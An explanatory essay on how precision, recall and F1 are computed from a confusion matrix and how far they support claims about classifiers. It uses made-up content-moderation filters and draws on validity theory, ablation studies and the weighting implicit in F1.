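# Precision, recall and F1 as evidence for claims about classifiers, and where they stop applying

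## The confusion matrix and the measures taken from it

A classifier assigns each case it receives one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter sorts mail into spam and ordinary mail, and a screening test sorts patients into those who probably have a disease and those who probably do not. Researchers usually report a classifier's quality with a few ratios, above all precision, recall and the F1 score, which they compute from a small table of counts called the confusion matrix. How much readers can conclude from a good score depends on what goes into the table.

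Filter A, a made-up classifier, screens messages on a chat service for harmful content. It reads 10,000 messages, each of which people have already judged harmful or not. These judgements are the reference labels, with which an evaluator compares the filter's answers. A positive case is one that has the property the classifier looks for, which here is harm. People judged 1,000 of the messages harmful, so the prevalence (the share of cases that are positive, also called the base rate) is 10%.

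Filter A flags 1,000 messages, of which 800 are harmful and 200 are not. Of the 9,000 messages it does not flag, 200 are harmful.

| | Harmful by reference label | Harmless by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 true positives (TP) | 200 false positives (FP) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives (FN) | 8,800 true negatives (TN) | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

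In each name, "positive" or "negative" is the filter's answer, and "true" or "false" is whether that answer matches the reference label. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, gives an example of each kind of error. The false positive is a writer's harmless disclosure about themselves, which a model flagged as unsafe. The false negative is a sentence proposing to bar disabled children from public schools, which contains no slur and was missed by a model with few false positives.

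### Six measures from four counts

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, TP/(TP+FP). For filter A that is 800 out of 1,000, or 0.80. In medicine, this ratio is called positive predictive value.

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, TP/(TP+FN). Filter A correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 messages that the reference labels count as harmful, so its recall is 0.80. Precision divides the same 800 by the number of messages the filter flagged. The two ratios are equal for filter A only because it flags exactly as many messages as are harmful, and *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) works out the effect of that equality. Some studies report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. *Safety-Flag* gives miss rates of 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma, two dedicated moderation models, so their recall is 0.655 and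 0.498.

Specificity is the share of negative cases that the classifier leaves unflagged, TN/(TN+FP). It is the equivalent of recall for the harmless messages. Filter A leaves 8,800 of 9,000 harmless messages unflagged, so its specificity is 0.978. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 0.022.

Accuracy is the share of all cases on which the classifier and the reference label agree, (TP+TN) divided by the total. Filter A gets 9,600 of 10,000 messages right, an accuracy of 0.96. Nine tenths of the messages are harmless, so accuracy mostly reflects how well the filter classifies those. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight by averaging recall and specificity. For filter A, it is the average of 0.80 and 0.978, or 0.889.

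F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To get a harmonic mean, one averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result. The reciprocal of precision is (TP+FP)/TP and the reciprocal of recall is (TP+FN)/TP. Their average is (2TP+FP+FN)/2TP, and turning that upside down gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Filter A's F1 is 1,600/2,000, or 0.80. The harmonic mean of two unequal numbers is below their ordinary average and closer to the smaller one, so excellent precision cannot make up for very poor recall, or the reverse.

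*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial that works through constructed examples, maps 22 measures that come from the same four counts, so they contain very little independent information. Powers shows that recall, specificity and prevalence together determine every ratio that can be taken from the table. Precision, recall and F1 do not, because F1 is calculated from the other two and none of the three uses the number of true negatives. A reader who knows only that filter A scored 0.80 on all three cannot tell whether it was tested on 9,000 harmless messages or 500.

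With more than two labels, the confusion matrix has a row and a column for each label. An evaluator calculates precision and recall for each label by treating it as the positive one, and balanced accuracy becomes the average recall over all labels (macro recall). Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ widely. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, with three labels of 800, 150 and 50 cases, accuracy is 0.890 and balanced accuracy is 0.694.

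### The threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, rather than a label, and whoever runs the system picks a threshold above which a case counts as positive. The confusion matrix therefore describes a model at a particular threshold, and moving the threshold can change all four counts even though the model stays the same.

Lowering the threshold can only add cases to the flagged group, so recall cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. Precision usually drops, because the newly flagged cases have lower scores and are less often positive, but it can rise. If the next ten messages below filter A's threshold were all harmful, flagging them would raise its precision from 0.800 to 0.802.

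Baygin and colleagues show the usual pattern on constructed scores for 2,000 test cases, of which 200 are positive. They apply five thresholds to the same scores:

| Threshold | Positives caught, of 200 | False positives, of 1,800 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | 190 | 348 | 0.950 | 0.353 |
| 0.353 | 184 | 239 | 0.920 | 0.435 |
| 0.415 | 178 | 176 | 0.890 | 0.503 |
| 0.500 | 164 | 108 | 0.820 | 0.603 |
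| 0.568 | 156 | 67 | 0.780 | 0.700 |

The model is the same in every row. A paper could truthfully report any one row, but a reader who saw only the top row would get a rather different idea of the system from a reader who saw only the bottom one.

The same trade-off appears in working systems. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar images for a type of ocean wave and sends its detections to experts for checking. On images that experts had already judged, the classifier had a recall of 0.963 and a precision of 0.192 at a threshold of 0.5, with 26,472 false positives. At 0.80, false positives fell to 6,193 and precision rose to 0.464, while recall dropped to 0.818. The higher threshold greatly reduced the experts' checking without any retraining, but it did not make the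 model better at telling waves from other things.

Some classifiers have much higher precision than recall. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested a model named Laya on HateXplain, a collection of posts with hate-speech labels, and measured 72.3% precision and 6.1% recall. At those rates, for every thousand hateful posts, the model catches about 61 and wrongly flags about 23 harmless ones. A team that wanted to remove only the plainest cases might accept this, but the result would be close to useless for estimating how much hate speech a site carried.

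Now put a second made-up classifier, filter B, on the same 10,000 messages. It flags 1,375 of them, 950 harmful and 425 harmless.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 800 | 950 |
| FN | 200 | 50 |
| FP | 200 | 425 |
| TN | 8,800 | 8,575 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.691 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.978 | 0.953 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.953 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.889 | 0.951 |

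Filter B catches 150 more harmful messages than filter A and wrongly flags 225 more harmless ones. Both have an F1 score of 0.8 (1,600/2,000 for A and 1,900/2,375 for B). A has slightly higher accuracy, but B has much higher balanced accuracy. Whether B is a different program or the same program as A with a lower threshold cannot be determined from the counts alone.

Real filters can have nearly the same F1 and still make different errors. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for logged conversations with AI assistants and compares it with other models on 3,195 user requests, 1,479 of them harmful. The filter reached an F1 of 88.8%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model given the same written policy, reached 88.5%. The filter wrongly flagged 199 harmless requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly flagged 148. These figures imply that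 the filter caught about fifty more harmful requests, in exchange for about fifty more false alarms.

For this reason, a claim about a deployed classifier has to name its threshold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, treats precision and recall at the classifier's threshold as more relevant than average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Average precision is useful for comparing models, but a safety argument concerns one classifier at one threshold.

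### What the table requires

Four conditions must hold before anyone can fill in a confusion matrix. They are easy to overlook with spam filters, where they all hold more or less by default.

The evaluator must be able to count cases, which is harder with conversations than with single messages. Ovalle and colleagues score each turn of a conversation as a separate example, with the earlier turns as context. Someone who counted whole conversations, and called one harmful if any turn in it was harmful, would get a different matrix from the same filter and logs.

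The evaluator must also fix the set of labels in advance and assign every output to one of them, even when the output doesn't match any. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of the models in the same comparison, answers "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe", while the test has only two labels. When Ovalle and colleagues count "Controversial" as harmful, the model's F1 on requests is 78.4% and it flags 29.3% of harmless requests. When they count it as harmless, the figures are 64.0% and 5.9%. If a model returns no usable answer, they score it as a miss when the item was harmful and as a false alarm when it was not. Both rules are reasonable, but they are the evaluators' choices and they affect the score.

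Every case needs a reference label, including the cases that the classifier did not flag. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the default moderation of the social network Bluesky. They first judged 1,000 posts that the service had labelled, drawn about evenly from nine categories of harm, and agreed with the service on 83.7% of them. This gives a precision but not a recall, because the sample excludes the unsafe posts that the service missed. To estimate recall, they also judged 1,000 random posts from the whole stream and found 27 unsafe ones, of which the service had labelled 6, for a recall of 0.222. This figure is rough, since it would change by almost four percentage points if the service had labelled one more or one fewer of the 27.

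The last condition is that the evaluator can treat all the errors in one cell as alike, which is hard to accept for harmful content. The audit's "unsafe" category includes both posts that Bluesky labels as rude and posts that threaten violence. Ovalle and colleagues report that their filter, when set to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, misses 317 harmful ones, including 24 about biological weapons and 17 that involve hate or harassment. Each miss adds one to FN. The standard formulas weight these errors equally, but an evaluator can split the table by category, as Ovalle and colleagues do, or give each kind of error its own weight.

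Powers states similar assumptions at the start of his derivations: a single condition that is either present or absent, one model that makes the predictions, and one "gold standard" labelling to compare them with.

When the conditions hold, the counts describe how often one classifier, at one threshold, agreed with one set of reference labels on one set of cases. Researchers generally want to claim more, such as that filter A would make a chat service safer, that it would do as well on next year's messages or in another community, or that a new component explains why it works. Readers encourage this because, as Baygin and colleagues observe, they tend to treat a reported score as a property of the model, when it also depends on the test set, the threshold and the unit of counting. *Validity in Design Science* (Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues, 2025), a study of research that builds and evaluates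 new systems and methods, treats precision, recall and F1 as measures that can help establish validity (roughly, the degree to which evidence supports a claim), not as types of validity themselves. It also holds that they do not apply to some kinds of contribution, such as design theories.

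## What validity means, and why a score is evidence for it

Whether F1 could count as a type of validity depends on what validity is, and psychologists and educational testers have disagreed about that for a century. Their problem is similar to that of someone reading filter A's results. A tester wants to use each person's score on a set of questions to conclude something about their intelligence or anxiety, which nobody can observe directly.

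According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers treated validity as a statistical index from 1900 to 1950. They gave people a test, took some outside measure of the same people, called the criterion, and reported how closely the two agreed. F1 would fit well into that tradition, since it also measures how well a system's answers match an outside standard.

### Accounts of validity from psychology

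Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained why agreement with a criterion is often not enough to show that a test is valid. They kept the older, criterion-based kind of validity and split it in two. A tester studies predictive validity by comparing the test with a criterion obtained later, and concurrent validity by comparing it with one obtained at about the same time. For instance, a school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test would compare the two for concurrent validity. Content validity depends on whether the questions fairly sample the questions the tester cares about. Construct validity, which was new in 1955, matters when a tester claims that a test measures some attribute (a construct) for which there is no agreed criterion.

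In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, a reader needs only the coefficient and a description of the sample and conditions. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, more results are needed, because the same correlation is compatible with other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. A theory of anxiety determines which of these correlations count as support. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that testers validate "a principle for making inferences" rather than the test itself, and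 that a single coefficient cannot generally express construct validity.

Psychologists were also willing to doubt the criterion. They first valued the Binet intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists trusted the scale and looked for what had distorted the teachers' opinion. An evaluator whose filter disagrees with the annotators may likewise have to consider that the annotators are wrong.

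Messick's 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argued that the separate types of validity were aspects of one thing. In his view, validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores and the actions they base on them, not of the test alone. He used "score" for any summary of consistent performance, which is broad enough to include F1. He wrote that an interpretation can go wrong because the test leaves out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or because something outside the construct raises or lowers scores. For example, difficult English in a history exam can make poor readers' marks too low for their knowledge of history, and clues in the question format can make some people's marks too high. Messick called the second effect construct-irrelevant easiness, and it has a close counterpart in machine learning.

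The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this way of thinking into a procedure, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt to machine learning. A researcher first writes down the intended conclusion and every assumption needed to reach it from the score. The researcher then collects evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion wherever the evidence falls short. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the structure in a formula:

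M(F) ∧ A → I.

Here M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference. The score alone does not imply I, and a more ambitious inference needs more assumptions.

Something like Kane's view is now the official one in American testing. Shepard (2016) reports in *Evaluating test validity* that the joint standards of three professional associations define validity by how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that this definition combines two different things, support for what a score means and support for using it. Someone might want to separate them because Filter A could detect harm and it could still be a bad idea to let it delete messages without a human check.

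Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected the emphasis on interpretation. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anybody has collected evidence for it. By this definition, filter A is a valid detector of harm if differences in the harmfulness of messages cause differences in its output. A filter that reacted only to swear words could score well where harm and swearing occur together, but it would not be valid.

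Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two positions as complementary, because Borsboom and colleagues describe what validity is and Kane describes how a researcher can justify a claim to it. The dispute matters less for the status of F1 than one might expect. If validity is support for an interpretation, F1 is part of that support, and if validity is a causal link between an attribute and some results, F1 summarises those results. Neither account equates validity with the score, as the older view does.

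### The framework of Larsen and colleagues

Larsen and colleagues apply the interpretation-based view to design science, their name for research that builds new artifacts (programs, models, methods, theories) to solve problems. They define validity there as the extent to which evidence supports researchers' knowledge claims about an artifact. They sort those claims into three types, and hold that researchers always support a claim by comparing the artifact with something else, which they call a reference entity.

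| Type of claim | What the researcher asserts | What the artifact is compared with | Subtypes of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The artifact is useful or performs well | An accepted standard, such as a rival system, a human expert or a current way of working | Efficacy (predictive or concurrent); characteristic |
| Causal | A particular part produces the performance | The same artifact with that part removed or replaced | Efficacy; characteristic |
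| Context | The result holds in the intended setting, or in others | The setting of the test against the intended setting, or against further ones | Ecological; external |

"Efficacy" refers to a comparison of outputs. The comparison tests concurrent validity if the reference outputs date from the same period as the data used to build the artifact, and predictive validity if they came later. Randomly splitting filter A's 10,000 messages into training and test sets would therefore give concurrent evidence, while training on messages up to June and testing on those from July would give predictive evidence. When there are no comparable outputs, researchers turn to characteristic validity, which usually relies on people's judgment. For example, one team had focus groups assess its proposed design principles for shared knowledge platforms.

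Ecological validity is higher the more closely the test setting resembles the artifact's intended setting. External validity requires success in more than one setting. Larsen and colleagues illustrate both with a financial literacy app that its developers built with participants in Cambodia and later adapted for Nepal.

The categories come from a review in which the first author and a team of assistants spent three years working through about 7,500 sources, in fields from medicine to law, and recorded 2,418 candidate validities. After merging duplicates and dropping types that were rare or had nothing to do with artifacts, they had 70 definitions and placed all of them in the framework. None of the 70 fell under causal validity, however. They base that category on what researchers do in their papers, for which the literature on validity had no established name.

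Every design science paper in Larsen and colleagues' sample made a criterion claim, at least implicitly. Half made a causal claim and 14% made a context claim. Larsen and colleagues think the last figure may be low because some papers had suitable evidence but never stated the claim. The papers come from information systems research, so the shares may differ in machine learning. Separately, two of the framework's designers independently sorted 79 evaluations from 32 randomly chosen papers. They agreed on 76.3%, and most of their disagreements were about what a paper was meant to claim. Even people who had spent years on the subject could not always tell what a result was supposed to support, so ordinary readers are unlikely to do much better.

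Larsen and colleagues' framework has no separate category for whether the measure is sound. It includes this in the researcher's duty to justify the standard of comparison, where it is easier to overlook. Kroop (2025), in *Artifact Validity in Design Science Research (DSR)*, proposes a rival list of five types of validity, two of them mandatory. "Purpose validity" is whether the artifact solves the problem it was built for, and "instruments validity" is whether the metrics measure what the evaluator intends. A count of logins meant to measure student engagement, for instance, may instead reflect technical faults. In tests of AI models, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem, reported in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. A widely reported bias test ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do.

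### Why F1 is not a type of validity

When Larsen and colleagues sorted the validity types, they left out accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and 25 similar terms, arguing briefly that metrics "do not employ a claim".

Validity is the degree to which a piece of evidence supports a claim, so a statement about validity needs to specify both.

An evaluator calculates F1 from three counts. The calculation doesn't require a claim, so filter A's F1 is 0.80 whatever the evaluator goes on to assert.

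How strongly a score supports a claim depends on the claim. The score of 0.80 is strong evidence that the filter often agrees with the annotators about messages on this chat service. It is weaker evidence that the filter will agree with them about next year's messages, and by itself it is no evidence that the filter's newest component explains the result.

The same F1 score can support one claim strongly, another weakly and a third not at all, so it is better described as evidence for a claim than as the claim's validity.

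The second step is the weak point, because computing F1 already involves comparing a classifier's output with reference labels, and criterion validity involves the same kind of comparison with a standard. On this objection, a score on held-out cases (cases kept back from training) is itself concurrent validity. Cronbach and Meehl support the objection when they grant that a coefficient, together with a statement of the conditions, adequately describes a test's predictive validity. Larsen and colleagues also write that an artifact's performance relative to the true values in a test set is a type of concurrent validity, which fits poorly with their decision to leave F1 out.

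The two statements can be reconciled, though Larsen and colleagues don't do so. Performance relative to true values is a comparison, and F1 is one of several measures for reporting the result. A single comparison of filter A with its annotators gives an F1 of 0.80, an accuracy of 0.96 and a balanced accuracy of 0.889. If each of these numbers were the filter's concurrent validity, the filter would have three concurrent validities. Cronbach and Meehl's concession also depends on stating the conditions, because their 0.50 has no meaning unless the test, the criterion and the sample are named.

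The objection is right about one narrow claim, that filter A would score about as well on further messages of the same sort. The score needs very little added to it to support this claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient: the test cases are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the claim concerns, and there are enough of them. By the law of large numbers, the average error on the test cases then approaches the expected error on new ones. F1 is not an average over cases, but it depends only on the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so it converges as they do. For filter A, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 0.82.

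For that claim, "concurrent validity" is harmless shorthand for the score. The shorthand becomes misleading when an author writes that the filter "is validated" and a reader takes this to cover the paper's other claims too.

### Four sentences from a results section

Suppose the paper on filter A claims that the filter has an F1 of 0.80, that it beats the previous filter, that a new feature (say, the age of the sender's account) causes the gain, and that the filter works on other platforms. An author could print all four claims under the same table of scores, but they need very different evidence.

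"F1 is 0.80" reports a calculation, which a reader can check from the confusion matrix. If the authors mean it to describe messages the filter has not yet seen, they need the three conditions above and some reason to think that what the annotators marked as harmful matches the paper's concept of harm.

"The filter beats the previous filter" is a criterion claim. Supporting it requires the older filter's results on the same 10,000 messages with the same labels, and thresholds that the authors chose by the same rule for both filters without looking at the test messages. An F1 copied from the older filter's own paper is not enough, because it comes from a different test set. Only the messages that exactly one filter classifies correctly help show which filter is better. If there are 300 of these and the new filter is right on 160, that is weak evidence that it is better, since 300 tosses of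 a fair coin could easily give the same split.

Authors must also justify their choice of baseline, because outperforming a system that everyone else has abandoned would mean very little. Larsen and colleagues compare two papers that introduced search tools for academic work. One tested its tool against the search engine EBSCOhost, and the other against both EBSCOhost and Google Scholar. Larsen and colleagues consider the second paper's claim stronger because researchers generally regard Google Scholar as the state of the art.

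If "beats" means "is more useful than", the evidence may have to come from outside the confusion matrix. Larsen and colleagues describe a prototype that helps aircraft maintenance staff find information between flights. Its developers gave advanced trainees either the prototype or the usual manuals and timed their searches. A similar trial for filter A would measure how many harmful messages users still saw, or how many hours moderators spent.

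### Ablation

"The new feature causes the gain" is a causal claim, and to support it researchers need to know how the filter would have done without the feature. They approximate this with an ablation study, in which they remove or replace one part of a system, keep everything else the same, and score the result on the same test cases. Larsen and colleagues trace the method to Newell's 1975 tutorial on speech understanding.

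One of their examples is CyberGate, a system that Abbasi and Chen presented in 2008 for analysing text in online communication. A feature is a measurable property of the text. Abbasi and Chen claimed that CyberGate's extended sets of features represented the information in messages better than the baseline sets common in earlier systems. They evaluated the extended sets for topic, opinion, style, genre and interaction separately, comparing each with the system that used all the features. This is more useful to other builders than a single score for the whole system, because it gives them evidence about each set they might want to reuse.

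Suppose researchers remove account age from filter A, retrain it, and see F1 fall from 0.80 to 0.77. They have shown that the version without account age did worse on these messages than the version with it. For several reasons, that result might still not support the claim they want to make.

The retraining matters because blanking out the account age in the already trained filter would probably have lowered F1 further, since that filter had learned to rely on it. That larger drop would measure how much the filter depends on account age, not how much better a filter built with account age is than one built without it.

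Tuning can also produce a gap. Most systems have settings that their developers adjust by trial and error. If they spent a month tuning the full filter and then reused its settings for the reduced one, part of the 0.03 gap comes from that tuning. A fair comparison gives both versions the same amount of tuning, on messages outside the test set.

Then there is chance. Training usually involves random numbers, which the developer fixes by choosing a "seed", and the same program can reach a different F1 with a different seed. Here are made-up results for five seeds:

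| Seed | F1 with account age | F1 without account age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The average gain is 0.02, about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With seeds 2 and 4, the filter did better without the feature. An author who ran only seed 3 would report a gain of 0.05 and might honestly believe it.

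More seeds and better tuning don't remove shortcuts in the data. Perhaps many of the harmful messages came from one raid, in which a group opened new accounts to harass people. Account age then identifies messages from the raid. Removing this feature lowers F1 with every seed, and on this test set the feature does cause the gain. But readers will understand the sentence to mean that account age helps to detect harm, and the feature may be useless once the raid is over. This is the counterpart of Messick's construct-irrelevant easiness, in which extraneous clues in a test raise scores. Ruling it out requires test messages in which account age doesn't track harm, such as threats from old accounts and friendly greetings from new ones.

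A score that does not fall when a component is removed is also hard to interpret. Larsen and colleagues suggest that comparing an artifact with a version that lacks one component can show that the component has no causal effect and can be removed, but that conclusion is premature when components overlap. Suppose that filter A also uses the number of messages a sender has posted, which tends to rise with the age of the account. Removing either feature might leave F1 at 0.80, while removing both might lower it to 0.74. The unchanged score shows that the filter can do without one feature as long as it has the others.

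Causal evidence need not involve F1. In another example from Larsen and colleagues, researchers built two versions of a tool for choosing how to connect a company's software systems, one with a particular kind of support and one without. Participants did the same design task, and experts then judged the errors in their designs.

### Other platforms

"The filter works on other platforms" is a context claim. All 10,000 test messages come from one chat service, so they are evidence about that service. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why they don't establish the wider claim: any set of observations fits many generalisations equally well. "Filter A finds harmful messages" and "filter A finds harmful messages by users of this chat service" agree on every message in the test, but only the first covers messages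 from a gaming forum. Testing 10,000 more messages from the same service would not help to choose between the two generalisations.

Supporting the claim requires labelled messages from the other platforms, scored at the threshold the filter would have there. Precision needs particular attention because it depends on how common harmful messages are. Success on one more platform supports a claim about that platform, but the claim as written only begins to have support when the filter succeeds on a varied set of platforms.

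The authors could also claim less. Larsen and colleagues point to a study of data collection in citizen science whose authors said their method was especially effective for open-ended tasks in large projects, and that they did not expect it to help with closed-ended tasks for paid online workers. "The filter works on public English-language chat, and we do not expect it to work on private messages" would also be a context claim, and much easier to support.

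Reynolds's main point is that two well-supported inferences do not automatically make a well-supported chain, so a buyer may have good evidence for each step but not for the conclusion. A platform might have a sound study of filter A's F1 and a sound study showing that its moderators remove more harmful posts when a filter assists them. If the moderators worked with a different filter, or at a different threshold, the first study does not support the second. Reynolds cites a case from legal research, where vendors advertised their AI tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) based on how they had built them. When other researchers later tested such tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

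## What F1 and other single-number summaries reward

Filters A and B make different errors but have the same F1, and any other single-number summary would also give some different filters the same score. Every filter is tested on the same 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless messages, so the number of harmful messages it flags and the number of harmless ones it flags fully describe its results. A summary has to combine those two counts into one number, and Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) list more than two dozen ways to do it in *Selecting a classification performance measure*. When they ranked four standard classifiers on two public data sets with ten of these measures, the order depended heavily on the measure.

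For F1, it is easy to work out which filters tie. TP+FP is the number of flagged messages and TP+FN is the number of harmful ones, so

F1 = 2TP / (flagged + harmful).

With 1,000 harmful messages, every filter with an F1 of 0.80 satisfies FP = 1.5 × TP − 1,000. A cautious filter that catches 668 harmful messages and raises 2 false alarms therefore scores the same as one that catches all 1,000 and raises 500. At this score, each additional harmful message caught makes up for 1.5 additional false alarms. This ratio comes from the F1 formula, not from a choice by the chat service. At an F1 of F, it is 2/F − 1, which is 3 false alarms per harmful message at 0.50 and about 1.2 at 0.90.

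Other summaries weigh caught messages against false alarms differently. Accuracy treats all errors alike, so one more caught message offsets one false alarm. Balanced accuracy divides the caught messages by 1,000 and the false alarms by 9,000, so one more caught message offsets nine false alarms. Filter B catches 150 more harmful messages than filter A and raises 225 more false alarms, or 1.5 for each extra message caught. A is therefore ahead on accuracy, B is ahead on balanced accuracy, and they tie on F1.

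*The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) places most of the familiar measures in one family. The evaluator gives each of the four outcomes an importance weight, and the score is the weighted count of correct answers divided by the weighted count of all answers. Equal weights give accuracy. F1 gives true positives a weight of 1, false positives and false negatives a weight of one half, and true negatives a weight of 0.

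### The weights inside F1

The usual description of F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall suggests that the two count equally. Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, rewrite it as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w = actual positives / (actual positives + flagged cases).

Filter A flags as many messages as there are harmful ones, so w, the weight on recall, is 0.5. Filter B flags 1,375, so its w is 1,000/2,375, or 0.421, and its weight on precision is 0.579. B's recall is high, at 0.95, but recall has less weight in B's F1 than in A's. With equal weights, B would score 0.820 and A would still score 0.80.

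Hand and Christen consider it a fundamental flaw that w, the relative weight F1 gives to precision and recall, depends on the program being tested. They think it should depend on the problem and the user instead. They liken the flaw to comparing one person's height in centimetres with another's in inches. They propose setting the thresholds so that all the systems flag the same number of cases, which gives them all the same w.

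One study compared four versions of a matching program on Cora, a collection of 1,295 records of 112 machine-learning publications. The program has to decide which pairs of records refer to the same publication. When F1 was plotted against the threshold, the curves of two versions crossed at about 0.7. This doesn't show where one version overtakes the other, because the versions flag different numbers of pairs at a given threshold, and F1 therefore gives recall a different weight for each. When the results were plotted against w, the weight on recall, one version was best whenever w was below about 0.55, two others were best above that, and the fourth was never best.

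The comparison with inches goes a little too far. F1 applies the same formula to both filters, and the changing weights appear only when someone rewrites it as an ordinary average. But how much a false alarm counts against a filter does change, and an F1 score does not mean that precision and recall are equally important.

Another complaint is that F1 has no meaning, because the harmonic mean of two probabilities is not the probability of anything. In *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) respond by transforming F1 into F1/(2 − F1), which equals the Jaccard coefficient, TP/(TP+FP+FN). This is the share of messages that are both harmful and flagged, among those that are at least one of the two. It is 0.667 for both filter A and filter B. Ranking systems by F1 always gives the same order as ranking them by this share, which has a plain meaning.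 The transformation doesn't change how much a false alarm counts relative to a miss.

F1 can also fail as a compromise between precision and recall. Piérard and colleagues report that it sometimes ranks systems exactly as one of the two would alone. A likely reason is the denominator in its formula, 2TP / (flagged + harmful). If every system flags far fewer cases than there are harmful ones, the denominator is close to the number of harmful cases, which is the same for all systems. F1 is then about twice the recall and ranks the systems much as recall would. If every system flags far more, the denominator is close to the number of flagged cases, and F1 is about twice the precision. An earlier paper from the same group, *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025), gives a formula for reweighting F1 so that its ranking lies midway between the other two. That midpoint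 is well defined, but it depends on which systems are compared, and a user who cares mostly about recall has no reason to want it.

### A rule that flags everything

A rule that flags every case has a recall of 1, and its precision is the prevalence p. Its F1 is therefore

2p / (1 + p).

At filter A's prevalence of 10%, a rule that flags every message has an F1 of 0.18, so 0.80 is an achievement. If two thirds of the messages were harmful, the same rule would score exactly 0.80.

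R-Judge is a published benchmark in which a language model reads stored records of what an AI agent did and judges whether each one is unsafe. Its headline score is F1 for the "unsafe" label. Because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports valid results for 21 models. Five of them scored below 0.690, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five can tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Always answering "unsafe" has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

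OpenAI's o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, have nearly the same F1, but their balanced accuracies are 0.76 and 0.52. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records as safe and had an F1 of 0.702, only 0.012 above the score for labelling every record unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 4% of the safe records. Its balanced accuracy implies that it labelled nearly all the unsafe records correctly, so its F1 must have been about 0.69 or 0.70.

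In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) found that developers commonly raised the scores of programs that label words as nouns or verbs by making them guess a word's most common label instead of using the sentence it appears in. For example, "water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always labels it a noun has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.947 for nouns. With "verb" as the positive label, the same program would have an F1 of 0, because it never finds a verb.

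When positives are common, a system can have a high F1 while getting every negative case wrong. People often explain these cases by saying that F1 ignores true negatives, but Wang and colleagues note that on a fixed test set, turning a false positive into a true negative does raise F1, provided there is at least one true positive.

### Choosing the threshold that maximises F1

Tuning for F1 can push an honest program towards the same rule. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the best threshold for a classifier whose scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the messages with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Their result follows from the formula F1 = 2TP / (flagged + harmful). Flagging one more message with score s adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2s to the numerator, which raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the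 current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best F1 that the classifier can reach. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same equation with calculus.

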